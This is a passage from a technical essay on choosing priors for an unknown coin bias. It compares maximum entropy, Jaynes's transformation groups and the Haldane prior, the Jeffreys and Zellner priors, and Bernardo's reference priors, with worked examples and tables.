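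Both measures in the table meet both requirements, and only Carnap's demand that learning be possible distinguishes them. He had also written that the principle of indifference leads to contradictions and must be abandoned, yet his own measure amounts to applying it twice, first to the counts and then to the orders within each count. Applying it once, to the sequences, gives the measure under which past outcomes never change the probability of the next one. Treating individuals alike is easier to defend than either use of the principle, although Carnap later limited even that requirement to individuals we have no prior reason to tell apart.

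### Making the tosses agree

A constraint that says how strongly the tosses are related does restore learning, even when we maximise entropy over sequences. Suppose we know that any two tosses, neighbouring or not, agree with probability 2/3. Every pair is subject to the same constraint, so by the general solution the probability of a sequence is proportional to e^(λA), where A is the number of pairs that agree. For r heads in n tosses,

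A = r(r−1)/2 + (n−r)(n−r−1)/2.

With two tosses, the sequences HH and TT each get weight e^λ, and HT and TH each get weight 1. The tosses match with probability e^λ/(e^λ + 1), which is 2/3 when e^λ = 2. HH and TT then have probability 1/3 each, and HT and TH have probability 1/6 each, the same as under the uniform prior on the bias.

With three tosses, either all three results are alike and all three pairs agree, or one result differs and only one pair agrees. If q is the probability that all three are alike, the constraint is q + (1−q)/3 = 2/3, so q = 1/2. Three heads then have probability 1/4 and each mixed sequence has probability 1/12, which again matches the uniform prior on the bias.

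Four tosses can split 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2, and the constraint no longer fixes the probabilities of all three splits. If x = e^λ, the total weights of the sequences with each split are 2x⁶, 8x³ and 6x², and the fractions of pairs that agree are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The constraint requires these fractions to average 2/3, so x⁴ = 2x + 3 and x ≈ 1.575.

| Split in four tosses | Pairs that agree | Agreement fixed at 2/3, entropy maximised | Uniform prior on the bias | Uniform prior on sequences |
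|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 6 of 6 | 0.398 | 0.400 | 0.125 |
| 3–1 | 3 of 6 | 0.408 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 2–2 | 2 of 6 | 0.194 | 0.200 | 0.375 |

After three heads, the probability of a fourth is 0.796 under the agreement constraint and 0.8 under the rule of succession. The two distributions over four tosses differ in entropy by only about 0.0002 bits, so the uniform prior on the bias gives nearly the maximum entropy possible for four tosses that agree this often.

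The two answers differ more as the planned sequence gets longer. With ten tosses, the uniform prior on the coin's bias θ gives each count of heads a probability of 0.091. Under the agreement constraint, the probability is 0.077 for ten heads, 0.106 for nine and 0.080 for five. In a very long sequence, the early tosses behave as if θ were either 0.211 or 0.789, with equal probability. This is because the entropy of a long sequence is nearly n times the average entropy of one toss. The constraint fixes the average squared distance of θ from 1/2, and for a given average, entropy is greatest when every possible θ is equally far from 1/2. After ten heads at the start of such a sequence, the probability of another is 0.789, compared with 11/12 under the uniform prior.

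Fixing the probability that two tosses agree at 2/3 yields the uniform prior on the bias only for two or three tosses. To get that prior for any number of tosses, we would have to fix the probability of k heads in a row for every k, which leaves nothing to maximise. The uniform prior also implies the figure of 2/3, and someone who did not already hold that prior would have no reason to choose it. If we fixed the probability of agreement at 0.6 instead, one head would raise the probability of another to 0.6. The example supports Jaynes's reply that the robot can learn once we tell it how the tosses are connected, but it also shows how much the user has to supply.

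### A probability of a probability

People often call θ "the unknown probability of heads", which makes a prior on θ sound like a probability of a probability. If a probability describes what somebody knows, it is odd for that person to be uncertain about it. De Finetti rejected the phrase for this reason. On his view, the θ in his theorem is only a parameter, and the prior on it expresses our beliefs about the frequency of heads in an endless run of tosses. We could be wrong about that frequency, unlike our own degree of belief.

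In *The Ap distribution and rule of succession*, Jaynes imagines examining a penny carefully, finding it round and well balanced, and giving heads a probability of 1/2. He also gives a probability of about 1/2 to there having been life on Mars. The penny's probability is much more stable. If the penny lands tails five times in a row, he will still say 1/2 for the next toss, but one new fact about Mars could change his mind completely.

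To represent the difference, Jaynes introduced a proposition A_p for each number p from 0 to 1. A_p means that the probability of A is p regardless of any other evidence. The ordinary probability of A is then the average of p, weighted by the density we give to each A_p. Nearly all the density for the penny lies close to p = 1/2, while the density for Mars is spread widely with the same average. If we assume A_p, earlier tosses don't change the probability of the next one, so five tails multiply the density at p by (1−p)⁵.

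How much the tosses change the probability of heads depends on how spread out the density is. If the density is Beta(1000, 1000), concentrated near 1/2, five tails lower the probability from 0.5 to 0.499. If it is uniform, they lower it to 1/7. *The Laplace-Jaynes approach to induction* (Porta Mana, Månsson and Björk, 2007) adds the extreme case of a trickster's coin, for which one toss shows how all later tosses will land, as it does for the drawer of two-headed and two-tailed coins.

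Jaynes denied that this involves a probability of a probability. In a passage that Porta Mana and colleagues quote, he explains that we merely label each hypothesis with the number it assigns to the event, and that avoiding the labels would be possible but tedious. A comment on the LessWrong post *The Ap Distribution* goes further and argues that A_p is the unknown parameter of Bayesian textbooks under another name. For a coin this is correct, since both lead to the same integrals. The question is harder to settle for Mars, where there is no series of trials and hence no long-run frequency for the parameter to represent.

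Porta Mana and colleagues propose an interpretation that covers both cases. They divide what a person knows into possible "circumstances", each of which would lead that person to a definite probability. Suppose I think Mars is equally likely to have had long-lived lakes or to have dried out early. I would give life a probability of 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. My overall probability is then 0.5, and evidence about the lakes would change it. The weight on 0.9 is the probability that Mars had long-lived lakes. For the inspected penny, every circumstance I consider plausible gives a probability close to 1/2, so evidence about the circumstances would not change my probability much.

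This approach also works when only a few trials are possible. De Finetti's theorem requires an endless sequence, and Porta Mana and colleagues consider it senseless to judge such a sequence exchangeable when only a few measurements are possible. They also object that the theorem takes the judgment of exchangeability as given, although people usually have reasons for it that they would like to analyse. The statistician I. J. Good had earlier similarly doubted that anyone would accept exchangeability without already having a notion of physical probability in mind. That seems plausible for coins, since most people ignore the order of the tosses because they believe that the coin's shape and the way of tossing stay the same. De Finetti's theorem does not need that belief, but someone choosing a prior on θ may well draw on it.

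### Why one half is not a whole prior

A probability of 1/2 for the next toss is therefore not a complete prior. Yudkowsky's *Inductive Bias* describes three urns, two of which give the first ball an even chance of being red. But the probability of drawing three red balls in a row is 1/12 for the urn with five balls of each colour and 1/4 for the urn filled according to a random number. These joint probabilities determine what a reasoner will infer from the draws.

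On this view, a prior assigns probabilities to whole sequences of observations. For ten tosses, it consists of 1,024 probabilities that add up to 1. Yudkowsky added in the discussion below his post that such a prior does not change as evidence arrives. Only the probability of the next observation changes, and the prior already determines how. Someone who is unsure which urn they face can average the three sets of probabilities. With equal weights, the probability that the first ball is red is 0.417. Drawing three red balls raises the weight of the random-number urn from 1/3 to 48/67, because that urn gave that result the highest probability. The probability that the next ball is red is then 0.65.

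A reasoner can use the same method to combine the two priors for a coin, giving probability 1/2 to the uniform prior on sequences, which is equivalent for predictions to assuming that the coin is fair, and 1/2 to the uniform prior on the bias. The first toss still has probability 1/2 of landing heads. After three heads, the probability of heads on the fourth toss is 0.7, between the 0.5 and 0.8 that the two priors give separately. If 1,000 tosses produce 500 heads, the probability that the coin is fair rises to 0.96. If they produce 600 heads, it falls to less than one in ten million, and the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.600, as the rule of succession gives.

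## Does the answer depend on how the problem is described?

The uniform prior on the bias depends on describing the coin by θ. We could instead describe it by φ = θ², the chance of two heads in a row. Each θ goes with exactly one φ, so anyone who knows nothing about θ knows nothing about φ either. But if we make the prior uniform on φ, the probability that θ is below some value t is t², so the density of θ is 2θ. The mean of θ is then 2/3, so the first toss lands heads with probability 2/3. The coin favours heads if φ is above 1/4, which has probability 0.75.

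Expressing ignorance with a uniform prior on the probability of two heads in a row gives θ the density 2θ, which is also what a uniform prior on θ becomes after one head. Doing the same for ten heads in a row gives the density that a uniform prior on θ would have after nine heads, and makes the probability of heads on the first toss 10/11.

One could reject φ because it treats heads and tails differently, and somebody who knows nothing has no grounds for doing that. That still leaves candidates other than θ. The chance that two tosses match, θ² + (1−θ)², also treats the two sides alike, and it lies between 1/2 and 1. Suppose we spread probability evenly over that range and split it equally between coins that favour heads and coins that favour tails. The density of θ is then |4θ − 2|, which is zero for a fair coin, and one head raises the probability of another from 1/2 to 3/4.

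| Quantity with a uniform prior | Heads on the first toss | Coin favours heads | Heads after one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, θ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Chance of two heads, θ² | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Chance of two tails, (1−θ)² | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that two tosses match | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Each row is the maximum-entropy prior for its own base measure, so maximising entropy cannot choose between them.

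### The list of possibilities

Maximum entropy needs no base measure for a finite list of outcomes, but its answer depends on which outcomes are listed. For a die, it gives a six probability 1/6 if we list all six faces, but 1/2 if we list only "six" and "not six". With the shorter list, an even split has 1 bit of entropy and a split of 1/6 and 5/6 has 0.65 bits, so maximizing entropy gives the worse answer.

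The short list omits the fact that "not six" covers five faces. We can restore it by minimising relative entropy with weights of 1/6 and 5/6, which makes the probability of a six 1/6 again. But those weights come from the longer list, so we need a reason to use that list. For a die, the reason is that the faces are physically alike. For an unknown coin, we could list either the sequences of tosses or the possible numbers of heads, and knowing nothing about the coin gives us no similar reason to prefer either list.

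Even a prior based on the number of heads depends on our choice of what to count. In *Gruesome predictions*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) imagines observing two emeralds, each green or blue. If zero, one and two green stones are equally probable, seeing a green stone first raises the probability that the second is green from 1/2 to 2/3, as with the coin. Neth then uses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue" for a stone that is green and observed first, or blue and observed second, and calls any other stone "bleen". Green followed by blue makes two grue stones, blue followed by green makes two bleen stones, and two stones of the same colour make one of each.

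If zero, one and two grue stones are equally probable, green–blue and blue–green each have probability 1/3, while green–green and blue–blue each have probability 1/6. The first stone still has probability 1/2 of being green. But if it is green, the probability that the second is also green falls from 1/2 to (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3.

The effect of this definition is temporary, because after the first stone "grue" means "blue", and a long run of green stones would lead us to expect green again. Goodman's puzzle is harder to escape if the change comes later. Suppose "grue" means green for the first hundred stones and blue after that, and we start with a uniform prior on the share of grue stones. If the first hundred stones are all green, the probability that the next one is blue is 101/102.

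Neth considers requiring exchangeability, which means that the order of the colours does not affect the probability. The grue prior meets this condition with two stones but not with three, where green–blue–blue has probability 1/4 and blue–blue–green only 1/12. But someone who thinks in terms of grue could require instead that the order of grue and bleen make no difference, which would exclude equal probabilities for the counts of green. Neth finds a better reason in the situation itself, since if we pick stones at random and their colour does not depend on when we look, we should not be certain of green–blue while ruling out blue–green. He adds that a subjectivist can treat the choice as a judgment about how to learn, with no objectively correct answer.

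For a coin, the appeal to the situation seems good enough, since few people think a coin changes sides at the hundredth toss, but this relies on knowledge about coins. The appeal is less clear if a machine might be doing the tossing. After ten tosses that alternate between heads and tails and end in tails, the rule of succession gives heads a probability of 1/2. Somebody who counts switches has seen nine in nine opportunities, and a uniform prior on the chance of a switch gives heads a probability of 10/11. Neth uses the same alternating pattern to show that someone with an exchangeable prior can learn only simple things.

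### Chords and cubes

The difficulty is older than maximum entropy. In the late nineteenth century, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. If we fix one end of the chord and choose the other uniformly on the circumference, the answer is 1/3. If we choose the chord's midpoint uniformly along a radius, the answer is 1/2, because the chord is long enough whenever its midpoint lies within half a radius of the centre. If we choose the midpoint uniformly over the area of the circle, the answer is 1/4.

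The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, gives a simpler case. A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and we want the probability that a cube's edge is shorter than 1 cm. A uniform prior on the edge length gives 1/2. But the same cubes have faces of up to 4 cm² and volumes of up to 8 cm³, and uniform priors on these give 1/4 and 1/8. In the same way, uniform priors on the coin's θ and θ² give different probabilities for the same event.

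Many writers say that such problems are badly posed until someone specifies which quantity has the uniform distribution. Van Fraassen replies that this abandons the principle of indifference, because the principle was supposed to supply that information. Shackel and Rowbottom argue in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle* that replacing indifference with maximum entropy does not solve the chord problem, and they find a further "revenge" paradox that affects only maximum entropy.

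### Indifference between problems

The first part of Jaynes's 1968 answer concerns the base measure. If we start with an even base measure on θ and change to φ, we have to transform the base measure too, and it becomes 1/(2√φ). Maximising entropy relative to this gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss, the same as before. The two descriptions conflict only if we use an even base measure for both. We still have to find the base measure that represents ignorance.

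Jaynes defended the idea of complete ignorance against the objection that it is too vague to use. He compared rejecting it to rejecting Euclidean geometry because physical points do not exist, and thought that inference needs it as arithmetic needs zero. He also pointed out that no density keeps the same form in every description of a problem, so the useful question is which description should have the uniform density.

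To answer this question, Jaynes used the requirement from the start of his paper that two problems with the same prior information should get the same prior. He applied indifference to problems, whereas Laplace applied it to events, which relies on intuition about which cases are alike. If a change turns one problem into another about which we have the same information, the prior must have the same form before and after the change. Such changes form a transformation group.

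In his example, two observers want to estimate the rate of a random event, and their watches run at different speeds. If the first calls the rate λ, the second calls it qλ, where q depends on the watches. They observe the same process, so the densities f and g they assign must agree after converting units, which means f(λ) = q g(qλ). If both are completely ignorant of the time scale, they are in the same state of knowledge, so f and g are the same function. Then f(λ) = q f(qλ) for every q, and only a density proportional to 1/λ satisfies this. It gives the same weight to rates between 1 and 10 per minute as to rates between 10 and 100.

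The same density applies to the cube factory if the unit of length is irrelevant. Van Fraassen calculates the probability that an edge is below 2 cm, given that it is between 1 and 3 cm, as log 2/log 3, or 0.631. The probability that a face is below 4 cm², given that it is between 1 and 9 cm², is the same. He calls this a real success for the approach, although it works only for ranges that exclude zero.

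### A population of confused believers

A bias has no units, so the group of transformations is less obvious. Jaynes was also uneasy about a density for θ, because it looked like a probability of a probability. He therefore imagined a large population in which each person holds a definite opinion about the probability of success (here, heads). Their opinions differ because they read different newspapers, and the density f(θ) describes how those opinions are distributed.

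Now everyone receives the same piece of evidence E and updates by Bayes' theorem. Someone whose probability of heads was θ moves to

θ′ = aθ / (1 − θ + aθ), where a = P(E given heads) / P(E given tails).

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, because the new odds on heads are a times the old odds. If a is 4, someone who started at 0.2 goes from odds of 1 to 4 to even odds, which is a probability of 0.5. Someone who started at 0.5 moves to 0.8, and someone who started at 0.8 moves to 0.94.

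Jaynes called the population completely ignorant, or totally confused, if the evidence leaves the distribution of opinions unchanged. Individuals change their minds, but the number of people in any range of θ stays the same. In the example, everyone between 0.2 and 0.5 moves to between 0.5 and 0.8, and everyone already there moves to between 0.8 and 0.94. The first two ranges must therefore contain equal numbers of people. The distribution must stay the same for every value of a.

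To find the density, let u = ln(θ/(1−θ)), the logarithm of the odds, which runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. Multiplying the odds by a adds ln a to u, so the evidence moves everyone the same distance along the line. The only distribution that stays the same after every such shift is one that is even along the whole line. Since

du/dθ = 1/θ + 1/(1−θ) = 1/(θ(1−θ)),

a density that is even in u becomes, in terms of θ,

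f(θ) = constant / (θ(1−θ)).

Jaynes obtained the same result without logarithms. He required f(θ)dθ = f(θ′)dθ′ for every a and differentiated at a = 1, which gives θ(1−θ)f′(θ) = (2θ−1)f(θ). The solution is f(θ) ∝ 1/[θ(1−θ)]. *Applications of the Beta Distribution Part 1* (2013) explains that one-dimensional priors of this kind, including 1/λ for a rate, are all uniform in other coordinates. Statisticians call the prior for a bias the Haldane prior, after J. B. S. Haldane, who suggested it in 1932.

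The Haldane prior favours strongly biased coins. Biases between 0.01 and 0.1 get about three times the weight of biases between 0.4 and 0.6. The area under the curve is also infinite, because log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so we cannot rescale the density to have area 1. Statisticians call such a prior improper. Jaynes suggested two ways to handle this. Complete ignorance may be an idealisation that no real problem quite reaches, in which case the density applies only over some finite range. The other approach, which he preferred, is to use the density as the base measure for maximum entropy and let further information determine the actual prior.

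### The jar, and one success and one failure

Jaynes supported his result with the example of a jar of unlabelled compound. If one sample dissolves, most people conclude that all of it will. Multiplying the Haldane prior by θ for one success gives 1/(1−θ). The area under this curve is infinite near θ = 1 and finite elsewhere, so the weight lies overwhelmingly on the hypothesis that every sample dissolves. Harold Jeffreys had already objected that the uniform prior gave too little weight to θ = 0 and θ = 1 to account for how scientists reason.

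Once we have seen at least one head and one tail, the area under the posterior is finite. After r heads in n tosses, the posterior is proportional to θ^(r−1)(1−θ)^(n−r−1), and its mean is r/n, the observed frequency of heads. For one head and one tail, both exponents are zero, so the posterior is uniform.

Jaynes used this to reinterpret the uniform prior of Bayes and Laplace as the knowledge of someone who has seen one success and one failure, rather than complete ignorance. He recommended it when we know that both results are physically possible, and called the Haldane prior a "pre-prior" for someone who is not sure of that. A person who has looked at both sides of a coin and found a head and a tail would presumably use the uniform prior.

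Knowing that both results are possible differs from having seen one of each, though. It excludes only θ = 0 and θ = 1, and leaves the Haldane density unchanged in between. Seeing one head and one tail multiplies the density by θ(1−θ), which reduces the weight of θ = 0.001 by a factor of 250 relative to θ = 0.5. Looking at the coin's two faces gives no reason for that reduction.

### Who chooses the transformations?

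Jaynes said that complete ignorance does not define a mathematical problem until we also specify which transformations turn the problem into an equivalent one. The choice of transformations is therefore an input, and the derivation for the coin depends on whether the population he imagines is a good model of knowing nothing.

Kevin Van Horn rejects this derivation in *Unofficial Errata and Commentary for E. T. Jaynes's Probability Theory*. He considers the jar irrelevant because we know a good deal about solubility. If we keep the compound, temperature and quantities the same, we expect the same result every time, so we believe that θ is close to 0 or 1. This seems right, and it means that the jar supports the Haldane prior for compounds but not for things we are ignorant about.

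Van Horn also sees no reason why an unchanged distribution of opinions should represent ignorance. Some evidence, such as a record of earlier trials, ought to change the distribution, so Jaynes's condition can apply only to certain kinds of evidence. A further objection is that a, the ratio that measures the strength of the evidence, depends on the person. Suppose the evidence is that the coin came from a joke shop. Someone who has read that joke shops sell two-headed coins will raise their probability of heads, while someone who has read about two-tailed coins will lower it.

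This last objection does not always defeat the argument. If people's readings of the evidence don't depend on their starting views, their log-odds shift by different amounts, but an even spread stays even. If those who already favour heads also tend to read the evidence as favouring heads, few people remain near even odds and the argument fails. The second case looks more likely where newspapers have divided people's opinions.

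Van Horn prefers the uniform prior on the bias. He reaches it by maximising the entropy of the number of successes in N trials, as we did earlier for 100 tosses, and letting N grow. But he has misgivings about this method too, because maximising the entropy of the individual results instead would rule out learning. He concludes that any prior that allows learning is informative in some sense, since it implies at least that the trials share some influence.

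Other writers have looked for better reasons to use the same transformations. The computer scientist Manfred Jaeger (2003), in *A Representation Theorem and Applications to Measure Selection and Noninformative Priors*, warns that a different story, as plausible as Jaynes's, might justify a different prior. He uses the example of a traffic survey in which some assistants count vehicles and others count the people in them. He argues that a project leader who knows nothing about the shares of buses, cars and bicycles should have the same expectations of both tallies. Changing from one tally to the other multiplies each share by its own constant and rescales the results to sum to one. For two kinds of vehicle, this is exactly Jaynes's transformation.

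The example requires extreme ignorance. Suppose there are only buses with ten people each and cars with an average of 1.5. A uniform prior on the buses' share of vehicles gives a probability of 0.87 that buses carry most of the people, and most project leaders would expect buses to have a larger share of people than of vehicles. Someone whose expectations are the same for both shares must regard every ratio of buses to cars, from one in a billion to a billion to one, as equally plausible on a logarithmic scale.

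Jaeger also proves a general result that does not depend on a story. He considers changes to a probability distribution that keep possible cases possible and impossible cases impossible, and that turn mixtures of distributions into mixtures. With three or more cases, the only such changes are the rescalings in his example, and the Haldane prior is the only one they leave unchanged. The theorem does not hold for two cases, because any stretching of the interval from 0 to 1, however uneven, meets the conditions if it keeps values in order. The theorem therefore supports the Haldane prior much better for a die than for a coin. *A Noninformative Prior on a Space of Distribution Functions* (2017) also extends Jaynes's argument to any number of outcomes, but takes ignorance about all rescaled versions as its starting point.

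In 1973 Jaynes argued that symmetry gives Bertrand's chord problem a unique solution. The problem does not specify the circle's orientation, size or position, so he reasoned that none of them should affect the answer. From this he derived the answer 1/2, and confirmed it by throwing long straws at a circle drawn on the floor. *The Fallacy of Intrinsic Distributions* (Nathan, 1984) disputed that the solution is unique, and *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) derived all three of Bertrand's answers from the same three symmetries.

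Drory did this by changing how we pick the chord. A straw thrown across two overlapping circles marks a chord in each, and the two chords have different midpoints. Requiring that the position of the circle not matter then gives 1/2. If we instead throw a dart with a straw pivoted on it, and turn the straw until the dart is at the midpoint of the chord, the same midpoint belongs to different chords in the two circles, and the same requirement gives 1/4. A third method, which uses a spinning needle to choose a point on the circumference and then a direction from it, gives 1/3. Drory concludes that the analysis was a description of throwing straws, so the straws did not confirm an abstract analysis. Jaynes's confused population similarly determines what counts as the same problem for the coin.

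Van Fraassen reports an example that Peter Milne used against this approach, and it is even closer to the coin. A glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. Suppose we treat the share of water as a positive quantity whose unit doesn't matter, as we did with the length of a cube's edge. The probability that the glass is at least half water is then 0.267. If we treat the ratio of wine to water in the same way, the probability is 0.5. With heads for water and tails for wine, the ratio corresponds to the odds, and the second answer uses the Haldane prior restricted to biases between 0.1 and 0.9. We could defend using the ratio because it treats the two liquids alike, but the chance that two tosses match also treats heads and tails alike, so this symmetry doesn't single out the ratio.

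Jaynes's results also conflict when we combine them. Philip Goyal, in *Prior Probabilities: An Information-Theoretic Approach*, notes that a prior on the probabilities of many outcomes implies a prior on anything that depends on them, including the mean and spread of a bell curve. The many-outcome version of the Haldane prior implies priors for the mean and spread that contradict the generally accepted ones, so Goyal infers that the derivation contains a faulty assumption. Jaynes himself derived the usual prior for an unknown spread from transformation groups in the same 1968 paper.

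Using the Haldane prior as a base measure, as Jaynes preferred, fails for the most natural constraint, a known expected bias. If that bias is 0.3, as it was for the coins from the workshop, the general solution is e^(λθ)/(θ(1−θ)), whose area is infinite whatever λ is. If we make the area finite by excluding biases within one in a million of 0 and 1, the prior gives a probability of only 0.15 to biases between 0.1 and 0.9. One head then raises the probability of another from 0.3 to 0.89, compared with 0.50 under the even base measure. As we move the cutoff closer to 0 and 1, the prior approaches a probability of 0.7 for a two-tailed coin and 0.3 for a two-headed one. Our conclusions therefore depend mostly on the choice of cutoff, which *Applications of the Beta Distribution Part 1* also lists as an unsolved issue.

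Data do not always remove the problem either. Jaeger mentions that John Skilling rejected the Haldane prior in 1985 because it stays improper after unreliable observations. Suppose the person reporting the tosses misreads one in a hundred. A coin with θ = 0 could then still produce reports of heads, so the area next to 0 stays infinite no matter how many tosses are recorded.

This matters for maximum entropy in general, because without constraints the principle returns the base measure. *The marginalization paradox and the formal Bayes' law* (2007) concludes that we cannot call maximum entropy an objective procedure if we cannot define a meaningful prior for ignorance. That conclusion seems hard to avoid for the bias of a coin, but it is less convincing for the die with an average of 4.5, whose faces are physically alike, which is a reason to start from equal weights.

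## Which prior on the bias best expresses ignorance?

Maximising entropy requires a base measure that the principle cannot supply, so statisticians have looked for other ways to choose a prior for an unknown bias θ. The main candidates are the uniform prior, the Haldane prior, which Jaynes derived from his confused population, and the priors named after Harold Jeffreys and Arnold Zellner. All four treat heads and tails alike, but they differ in how much weight they put on coins that nearly always land the same way, and so in how much a few tosses change the forecast.

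### The Jeffreys prior

Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist who also wrote on probability, wanted a rule that would lead to the same prior whatever quantity we use to describe the coin. Berger, Bernardo and Sun, in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism*, give the rule he arrived at: make the density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. This is the average squared rate at which the log-probability of a result changes as we vary the parameter. For one toss the rate is 1/θ if the coin lands heads and −1/(1−θ) if it lands tails, so

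I(θ) = θ × 1/θ² + (1−θ) × 1/(1−θ)² = 1/(θ(1−θ)).

The Jeffreys prior is therefore 1/(π√(θ(1−θ))), which is Beta(1/2, 1/2). If we describe the coin by φ = θ² instead, the derivative of the log-likelihood is multiplied by dθ/dφ, and so is the square root of the Fisher information I. A density changes by the same factor, so both descriptions give the same prior.

Fisher information also measures how easy it is to tell two coins apart by tossing them. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the frequency of heads typically strays from 0.5 by about 0.05, but for a coin with θ = 0.01 it strays from 0.01 by only about 0.01. It is therefore easier to tell a bias of 0.01 from 0.03 than a bias of 0.50 from 0.52. The Jeffreys prior gives equal probability to ranges of θ whose endpoints are equally easy to tell apart, which puts more weight near 0 and 1.

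A drawback of the Jeffreys prior is that it depends on the experiment. Suppose we toss a coin until it has landed heads three times, and this takes ten tosses. Jeffreys's rule then gives a prior density proportional to 1/(θ√(1−θ)), and the probability of heads on the next toss is 3/10.5, or 0.286. If we had planned ten tosses from the start and seen the same three heads, the probability would be 3.5/11, or 0.318. What we know about the coin is the same in both cases, so it is hard to read the Jeffreys prior as a description of ignorance about the coin alone.

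### Zellner's prior

Zellner, an American economist and statistician, proposed the prior that maximises the average information in the result of a toss minus the information in the prior itself. Information here means entropy with its sign reversed. With an even base measure on θ, the quantity to maximise is the entropy of θ minus the average of h(θ), the entropy of one toss in nats. The solution is proportional to

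exp{−h(θ)} = θ^θ (1−θ)^(1−θ),

which is twice as high at 0 and 1 as at 1/2. When we maximised the entropy of the bias and n planned tosses together, the result was exp{n h(θ)}. Zellner's criterion has the opposite sign, so it favours coins whose tosses are predictable.

His answer depends on the uniform base measure. According to *Unofficial Errata and Commentary for E. T. Jaynes's Probability Theory*, Zellner considered the choice of base measure a separate problem, much like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The comparison seems to understate the importance of the choice, because switching temperature scales doesn't change the temperature, while using a uniform base measure on θ² instead of θ gives a different prior on the coin's bias.

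### The candidates compared

*Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) lists the scales on which the uniform, Jeffreys and Haldane priors are each flat. Zellner's prior is not flat on any commonly used scale.

| Prior | Density proportional to | Even in | Probability that θ is below 0.1 or above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | θ | 0.20 |
| Zellner | θ^θ (1−θ)^(1−θ) | – | 0.27 |
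| Jeffreys | 1/√(θ(1−θ)) | arcsin √θ | 0.41 |
| Haldane | 1/(θ(1−θ)) | log-odds | undefined (infinite area) |

Under the Jeffreys prior, the probability of heads on the next toss after r heads in n tosses is (r + 1/2)/(n + 1). *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives this formula beside Laplace's own. The Haldane figures marked with an asterisk are limits, because the posterior has infinite area until we have seen both a head and a tail.

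| Results so far | Uniform | Zellner | Jeffreys | Haldane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 2/3 = 0.667 | 0.696 | 3/4 = 0.750 | 1* |
| 3 heads in 3 tosses | 4/5 = 0.800 | 0.829 | 7/8 = 0.875 | 1* |
| No heads in 10 tosses | 1/12 = 0.083 | 0.072 | 1/22 = 0.045 | 0* |
| 7 heads in 10 tosses | 0.667 | 0.678 | 0.682 | 0.700 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 tosses | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

The choice between the uniform and Jeffreys priors hardly matters once the data contain a fair number of both results. Berger and colleagues take 5 successes in 30 trials, for which the uniform prior gives an average θ of 0.188 and the Jeffreys prior 0.177. They call the difference negligible because the uncertainty in θ is about 0.07 with either prior. The difference is serious only when all the results are the same. After ten tails, the uniform prior makes heads on the next toss almost twice as probable as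 the Jeffreys prior does.

### Information expected from the tosses

The statistician José Bernardo proposed another criterion in a 1979 paper on what he called reference posteriors. An ignorant person has the most to learn, so Bernardo looked for the prior under which we expect to learn the most about θ from the data. The expected information is the entropy of our forecast of the data minus the average entropy that would remain if we knew θ.

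For a single toss, the forecast has 1 bit of entropy under any prior with mean 1/2. Under the uniform prior, an average of 0.721 bits would remain if we knew the bias, so we expect to learn 0.279 bits about the bias from the toss. Under the Jeffreys prior, we expect to learn 0.443 bits. The maximum is 1 bit, which only one prior achieves, by putting probability 1/2 on θ = 0 and 1/2 on θ = 1. This is the drawer of two-headed and two-tailed coins, where one toss reveals the bias. Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2017) point out in *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* that, for an experiment run only once, such a prior gives both outcomes equal weight beforehand, and the posterior simply matches what happened.

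Favano, Baniasadi and colleagues (2026), in *The Binomial Channel*, worked out the exact best priors for two and three tosses. Both put all their probability on three biases, 0, 1/2 and 1.

| Tosses planned | Weight on θ = 0 and on θ = 1 | Weight on θ = 1/2 | Information expected (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 each | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 15/34 each | 2/17 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 15/38 each | 4/19 | 1.25 |

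From three tosses, we would expect to learn 0.88 bits under the Jeffreys prior and 0.63 bits under the uniform prior. Favano and colleagues also proved that, for any number of tosses, there is exactly one best prior. It allows only finitely many biases, always including those of the two-headed and two-tailed coins.

These priors are absurd as descriptions of anyone's ignorance. Under the prior for three tosses, one head and one tail would make us certain that the coin is fair, and 700 heads in another 1,000 tosses could not change our minds. The prior also changes with the number of tosses we plan. Bernardo avoided both problems by imagining that the experiment is repeated without end and taking the prior that maximises the information in that limit. He called this the reference prior, and for a coin it is the Jeffreys prior. Favano and colleagues show that, as the number of tosses grows,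 the information expected under the Jeffreys prior approaches the maximum, which is about ½ ln(nπ/2e) nats for n tosses. For 1,000 tosses this is 4.59 bits, compared with 4.38 under the uniform prior.

Mattingly and colleagues object to the limit because nobody ever has infinite data. They prefer the prior for finite data because, in scientific models with many parameters, it drops the parameters that the planned experiment cannot determine. That is a reason to use it to simplify models, but it does not make it sensible to believe that a coin has only three possible biases.

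Mattingly and colleagues note a property that makes the criterion more appealing: the prior with the most expected information also minimises the worst-case gap between our forecasts and those of somebody who knows θ. If a two-headed coin is tossed twice, the informed forecaster's logarithmic penalty is zero. Ours is 2 bits under the uniform prior on sequences, 1.58 under the uniform prior on the bias and 1.42 under the Jeffreys prior. The best prior for two tosses puts weight on three biases, and the gap is 1.09 bits whichever of them is true. Minimising the worst-case total penalty led to a prior that never learns, but minimising the worst-case gap leads to one that learns fast.

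### Several meanings of "least informative"

The phrase "least informative prior" therefore covers several different requests, which lead to different priors on the same coin.

| What we want to be as large as possible | Prior on the bias |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the sequence of tosses | Certainty that θ = 1/2 |
| Entropy of the number of heads, for every number of tosses | Uniform |
| Entropy of the bias, with an even base measure on θ | Uniform |
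| Entropy of the bias minus the average entropy of a toss | Zellner |
| Information expected from one toss | Half on θ = 0, half on θ = 1 |
| Information expected from a very long run of tosses | Jeffreys |

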